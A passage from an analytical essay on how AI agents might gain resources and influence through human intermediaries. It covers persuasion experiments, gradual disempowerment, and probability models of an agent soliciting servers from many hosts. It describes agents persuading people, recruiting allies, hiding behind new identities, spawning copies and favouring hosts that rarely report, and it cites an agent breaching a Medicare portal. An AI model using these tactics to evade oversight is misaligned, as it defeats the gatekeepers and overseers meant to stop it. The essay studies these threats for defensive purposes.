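| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win bonuses of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place.

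The AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more and replying faster. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human message length and reply speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters.

Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants who heard more falsehoods were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. A client who expects bad advice to sound wrong may therefore be overconfident about refusing it.

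In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI system and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

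A threefold advantage in pence is weak evidence about decisions involving thousands of pounds. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may have no such advantage over someone the listener already trusts. They also instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the results do not show how often an AI adviser would try to persuade people unprompted. A persuasive system also needs access to its audience, which messaging services can deny.

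The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give. This is reassuring about elections a year away, but less so about Lena, who might choose a city the same afternoon and be unable to reverse the decision if she changes her mind.

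An adviser can also influence a client without making an argument. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and concludes that a system can gain real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final say. If the agent considers twelve cities and shows Lena three, she can reject all three but cannot choose a city she has not heard of. She could protect herself by asking for the full list or consulting a second adviser who has not seen the first one's answer.

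### Allies

There is less evidence about allies. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit human allies, but we can learn little about lasting loyalty from fourteen minutes of text about British policy. Customers' attachment to particular models is a closer case. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, and the company soon restored the older model for paying customers. Those users were openly asking for a product they liked, whereas Marco is secretly carrying out a model's plan when he hands over the password.

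Karim might refuse if he learned that his customer is an AI system. Marco already knows that, so he would need another reason to refuse, such as the threat of dismissal or prosecution.

### When handing over decisions pays

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone deceiving or persuading them. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. If AI systems can do the same work better and more cheaply, institutions can thrive even when people are doing badly.

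Suppose the trustees of a pension fund can either keep choosing its investments themselves or let an AI agent choose them. The agent earns 6 percent a year and the trustees earn 5 percent, so after ten years £100,000 grows to about £179,000 under the agent and £163,000 under the trustees. The fund's members will want to know why the trustees insist on deciding. If the trustees give way, they keep every legal power they had, including the right to dismiss the agent. But if all funds do the same, AI agents decide which companies get capital.

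The obvious objection is that the trustees can take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) addresses this in its definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough.

Much then depends on what "realistic" means. The company that He and colleagues studied could immediately restore human review of every change, but its reviewers would have to handle nearly 50% more changes. That is expensive but feasible, whereas restoring review would be much harder for a company whose staff no longer understood the code.

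Another objection starts from AI systems' legal incapacity. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems do all the work but earn no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if the systems did earn money, governments could tax it. The people who run the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control. The essay therefore argues that power will probably concentrate in a few human hands. It estimates that everyone losing power, even though developers have solved alignment, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

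One of the better arguments that legal incapacity matters is that ownership determines who receives a pension fund's profits. But the people who receive a business's profits don't necessarily decide how it earns them. Many shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, and an owner who discovers that her company is doing harm to stay competitive can stop the harm there but not at its rivals.

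In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit answers a related objection, that if one institution drifts, another will correct it. Economists may expect governments to correct a drifting economy, while political scientists may expect voters or the wider culture to correct a drifting government. Each expectation is reasonable on its own. But if all these institutions come to rely less on people at the same time, the one expected to make the correction will be weakening too. This reply is persuasive against the objection, but it does not show that all the institutions will weaken together or at the same speed.

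Critics also question the technical assumptions. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigible systems, which let people correct them, would address the problem directly, but acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues disagree. The commenter guesses that they expect people to lose influence even if everyone had an obedient AI representative. The trustees' example shows why that might happen, since their agent does exactly what they want and they still stop deciding. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. If that loss caused enough unrest to interrupt AI progress, people would have more time to respond.

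*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether handing over decisions is always bad. If the agent invests better than the trustees would and serves the members' interests, trustees who overrule it make the members poorer. The objection is sound, but the trustees still need a way to check that the agent continues to serve those interests, and they won't have one if nobody at the fund can judge an investment any more.

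### When a person is a check

A person is a check on an AI system if she is more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one. Her overall refusal rate does not show whether she is. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer who refuses every tenth request without reading it stops about 2 harmful requests and blocks about 98 harmless ones. A reviewer who refuses only 18 requests, 15 of them harmful, is a far better check, even though she approves more than 98 percent of requests.

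To stop an AI system from causing harm, a human intermediary has to see enough of the plan to recognise the harm, have time to look, and be able to refuse without losing her job or her customers. Her refusal also has to stop the action. The maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code in AISI's test met that last condition, because maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts.

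If any of these conditions isn't met, the system is mainly acting through the person, whatever their job title. The TaskRabbit worker had time and could have refused, but saw only the puzzle and the excuse the system gave. Julia sees the whole lease, so she is a check on the system when she has an hour to read it. Karim could become one too if the platform showed him what else the same customer had ordered that week.

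## How the number of actors changes the odds

An AI agent's chance of success grows with the number of possible helpers it can ask, and the faster that chance grows, the more those helpers weaken the limits on the agent. Simple arithmetic shows which facts matter most, though the probabilities used here are illustrative because nobody has measured how often gatekeepers grant such requests.

### Gatekeepers who decide independently

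Suppose an agent needs one server and asks *n* hosting companies in turn. Each company agrees with probability *p*, whatever the others decide. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1 percent, an agent that can ask only one company will almost certainly fail. If it can ask 1,000 equally strict companies, its chance of success is 63 percent, and with 5,000 it is 99.3 percent. Greater strictness can offset this increase. If *p* fell to 0.01 percent, the agent would need to ask about 10,000 companies to have a 63 percent chance.

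The formula also assumes that all the companies are equally strict. If one of the 1,000 always agrees and the rest never do, the average chance of agreement is still 0.1 percent, but an agent that asks everyone is certain to succeed. For a patient agent, the most permissive company matters more than the typical one, and the same applies to governments that compete for company registrations.

### Three large cloud providers and many small hosts

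The number of companies an agent can ask depends on how much computing power it wants. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together they had 61 percent, compared with 63 percent in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Oracle and Alibaba follow with 4 percent each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

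These revenue shares are a poor guide to who could supply a single server. A company with 0.1 percent of the market would take in about $168 million a quarter, which equals the revenue from 1.4 million servers at $40 a month each.

For a small job, the number of companies matters more than their size. In November 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Ordinary web hosting is also spread across many companies. The Internet Society's *Market Concentration* uses an index that adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Hosting for all websites scores 297, about what 34 equal companies would score. Hosting for the 1,000 most popular websites scores 1,392, equivalent to about seven. The choice of companies also depends on where the customer is, since *On the Centralization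 and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) found that concentration differs widely among 150 countries.

An agent trying to get 10,000 advanced chips has far fewer suppliers to ask. If only a dozen could fill the order and each had a 0.1 percent chance of agreeing, the agent's chance of getting the chips would be about 1.2 percent.

That number may be growing. "Neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out chips for AI, had 5 percent of the cloud market in early 2026 and a larger share of its AI segments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026). ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) reports that nine of them were among the 40 largest cloud providers by the second quarter. But John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told TelecomTV that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and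 that he expects consolidation.

### When many companies rely on one decision

If a thousand hosting companies all rely on the same identity check, their decisions are not independent. Suppose each attempt to rent a server needs the consent of an identity-checking firm, a payment company and a host. If each agrees independently with probability 10 percent, an attempt succeeds with probability 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1 percent. With 1,000 independent attempts, the agent's chance of renting at least one server is again 63 percent.

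Now suppose all 1,000 hosts use the same identity-checking firm, which decides once whether to accept the name the agent is using. Nine times out of ten the firm rejects the name, and every attempt fails. If the firm accepts it, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, so at least one will almost certainly succeed. The agent's overall chance falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, and would stay at about 10 percent even with 5,000 hosts.

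Many online businesses buy identity checks from specialist firms, such as Persona and Jumio, but they do not all use the same one. If five firms each served a fifth of the hosts and decided independently, the agent's chance would be about 36 percent. Hosts can share other decisions too. For example, some small hosts resell capacity from a larger provider, which can shut the agent out of many of them with one decision.

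A shared check makes the agent more likely to get many servers at once, which the 10 percent figure doesn't show. With or without the shared check, the agent gets one server on average from 1,000 attempts, but sharing groups the successes together, so it usually gets nothing and occasionally gets about ten. If it needs ten at once, its chance is roughly one in ten million when all the decisions are independent, but about 5 percent when the hosts share a check. A shared check therefore protects well against an agent that needs one host, but less well against an agent that needs many, because one forged passport can get it accepted by all of them.

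### Refusals that other gatekeepers hear about

A gatekeeper who refuses can also warn others. Suppose a gatekeeper grants each request with probability *p*, reports it with probability *d*, and otherwise refuses without telling anyone. If the first report ends the whole effort, the agent can keep asking only until it gets a grant or a report. Silent refusals delay the outcome but don't affect whether a grant or a report comes first, so the agent's chance of eventual success is *p*/(*p* + *d*).

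If *p* is 0.1 percent and *d* is 1 percent, reports are ten times as common as grants, and the agent succeeds in one case in eleven, or 9 percent of the time. If *d* is only 0.01 percent, grants are ten times as common as reports, and the agent succeeds 91 percent of the time.

The table compares the cases when the agent has a limited number of gatekeepers to ask.

| Assumption | 100 gatekeepers | 1,000 gatekeepers | 5,000 gatekeepers |
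|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, no reports | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| One of three consents shared by all | 6.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1% of requests reported | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% of requests reported | 9.5% | 60.7% | 90.5% |

Having more gatekeepers helps the agent while refusals stay private, because each one gives it another chance and a failed request does it almost no harm. Once gatekeepers share their refusals, each request also gives somebody a chance to stop the agent. With a 1 percent reporting rate, the agent makes about 91 requests on average, and the effort usually ends in a report. Gatekeepers beyond the first few hundred hardly matter, since the agent will seldom reach them.

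Reporting can be rare and still work, but it has to be more common than consent. If hosts recognise one such request in ten and report a tenth of those, the reporting rate is 1 percent. If they recognise one in a hundred and report a hundredth of those, it is 0.01 percent. A busy host's rate may well be closer to the lower figure, because a report takes staff time and may expose a customer's private data. An agent could also improve its odds by starting with hosts that rarely report anything.

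The formula assumes that a report takes effect immediately. OpenAI told Australia 29 days after discovering that its agent had breached the Medicare portal. In that time, an agent making ten requests a day could make 290 more. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of being granted, the agent would have a 25 percent chance of getting at least one more grant. But sharing reports faster also carries a risk, because one mistaken report could shut an honest customer out of every host.

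### The unilateralist's curse

Some people will give an AI system access because they think doing so will benefit everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why good intentions are a weak safeguard when any one of many people can act alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but his decision alone was enough to start a plague.

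In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of an action to society. Each estimate is the true value, *V*, plus a random error that is independent of the others' errors. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero. One person wrongly approves a harmful action with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F*(*x*), the cumulative distribution of the errors, is the chance of an error no greater than *x*. The chance that at least one person does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for the independent hosts.

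Suppose four university laboratories could each let an AI agent run their equipment, and doing so would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each laboratory estimates this value independently. If their errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each laboratory has a 16 percent chance of judging the access beneficial. The chance that at least one of the four grants it is about 50 percent. With twenty laboratories, it would be 97 percent.

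None of the laboratories in this example is selfish or biased, and their average estimate is probably close to the truth, but the most optimistic laboratory decides for all of them. Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse". Armstrong (2016) writes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid what every other bidder considers too much.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The laboratories could pool their evidence, hold a majority vote or follow an existing institution's rules. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at Asilomar the following year.

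A laboratory that cannot consult the others can still demand stronger evidence before it acts. It should ask what the access is probably worth, assuming all the others have decided against it. If the true value of such actions also varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each laboratory should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two laboratories, or above 1 when there are four.

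These remedies suit people who want the same thing but disagree about the facts. They would do little about a host that only wants the fee, or about Marco, who gave the agent a password because he preferred its management to Lena's. The model also assumes the errors are independent. An agent that sends all four laboratories the same persuasive request could make them all err in the same direction. If its wording made each laboratory overestimate the value of access by half a unit, the chance of at least one granting it would rise from 50 to 77 percent. Pooling their evidence would not help much if all of it came from the agent.

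The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree. If access would be beneficial, with a value of +1, and any of the four laboratories can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is 50 percent. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution, as a real example. Requiring more parties to consent therefore makes both harmful and beneficial access less likely.

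One objection to the whole argument is that much progress came from people who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

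That reply does not settle whether people today are too cautious or not cautious enough about giving AI systems access. The argument is stronger when nobody can undo the result, for example when a laboratory publishes an agent's code instead of lending the agent a server that it can later take back.

### Agents that return under another name

A warning helps other gatekeepers only if they can recognise the agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that starting a new copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a person's identity or creating a company. A refused agent may therefore come back looking like a new customer.

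Suppose again that hosts grant 0.1 percent of requests and report 1 percent, but that each report blocks only the name the agent is using. With one name, the agent's chance of success is 9 percent. With ten names it is 61 percent, because the agent fails only if a report comes before a grant under every name. If a report instead identifies the person whose card or passport the agent has borrowed, the agent has to find another lender before it can start again.

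Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identification for connecting an AI system's actions to a responsible human, and compare it to banks' identity checks. They expect people to resist it because anyone who runs an AI agent risks liability for what it does, so even careful users will prefer that its actions be hard to trace.

"Thick" identification is the harder task of telling one AI agent from another. It means finding lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty reaches the system that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why this is difficult:

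- One agent can start a swarm of copies, which could count as one agent or many.
- Models from different companies can work together on one task.
- An agent's model, instructions and memory can change gradually until nothing of the original is left.
- Some instances exist only for the length of a small job, while others run for years.
- A copy may include only the model, or also its instructions and memory, and two copies may each keep a different part of the original.
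- Nobody can yet read a system's goals reliably from its internal workings, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

A thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates why the number of actors matters. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one of them will not deter either.

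Hosting companies face the same choice when they block an agent. If fifty copies pursue one plan and a host blocks one of them, the other forty-nine can carry on. If the host blocks everything running on the same model, it may turn away thousands of customers whose agents have done nothing wrong. Thin identification avoids much of this difficulty, because a host that can trace all fifty copies to one account can close it without deciding how many agents there are.

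Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. An AI system would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend its money. AI managers that wanted to protect the company's assets would share the certificate only with systems that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt, leaving companies that each behave like a single agent and respond to fines.

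They do not expect enough people to adopt the scheme voluntarily, and suggest imposing it at chokepoints such as access to computing power. Rules for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone would cover 61 percent of the cloud market. Such rules could seriously restrict an agent that needs thousands of chips, but one that needs a single server could look for a small host that ignores them.

### How long help lasts

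When a gatekeeper agrees by mistake, the mistake matters less if somebody corrects it quickly. Suppose an agent obtains a new server every ten days on average, at random times, and hosts take 30 days on average to notice and shut each one down. The agent has three servers at a time on average. The chance that it has none at a given moment is *e*⁻³, or about 5 percent, so it has at least one about 95 percent of the time. If hosts shut servers down after three days on average, the agent has at least one only about 26 percent of the time.

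Halving how long each server lasts reduces the average number of servers as much as halving the rate at which hosts agree to help. This helps a host that cannot judge new customers well, because suspicious behaviour may be easier to recognise once the server is running. In the four incidents of 2026, though, it took between about three days and three months for anyone to notice. If the agent's servers lasted 90 days, it would have nine at a time.

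Even if a host withdraws access quickly, it will be too late to stop a task that takes an hour, and it may only interrupt a longer project. If the agent stored its work on a second machine, it can resume when another host agrees to run it. Otherwise, it has to start again.
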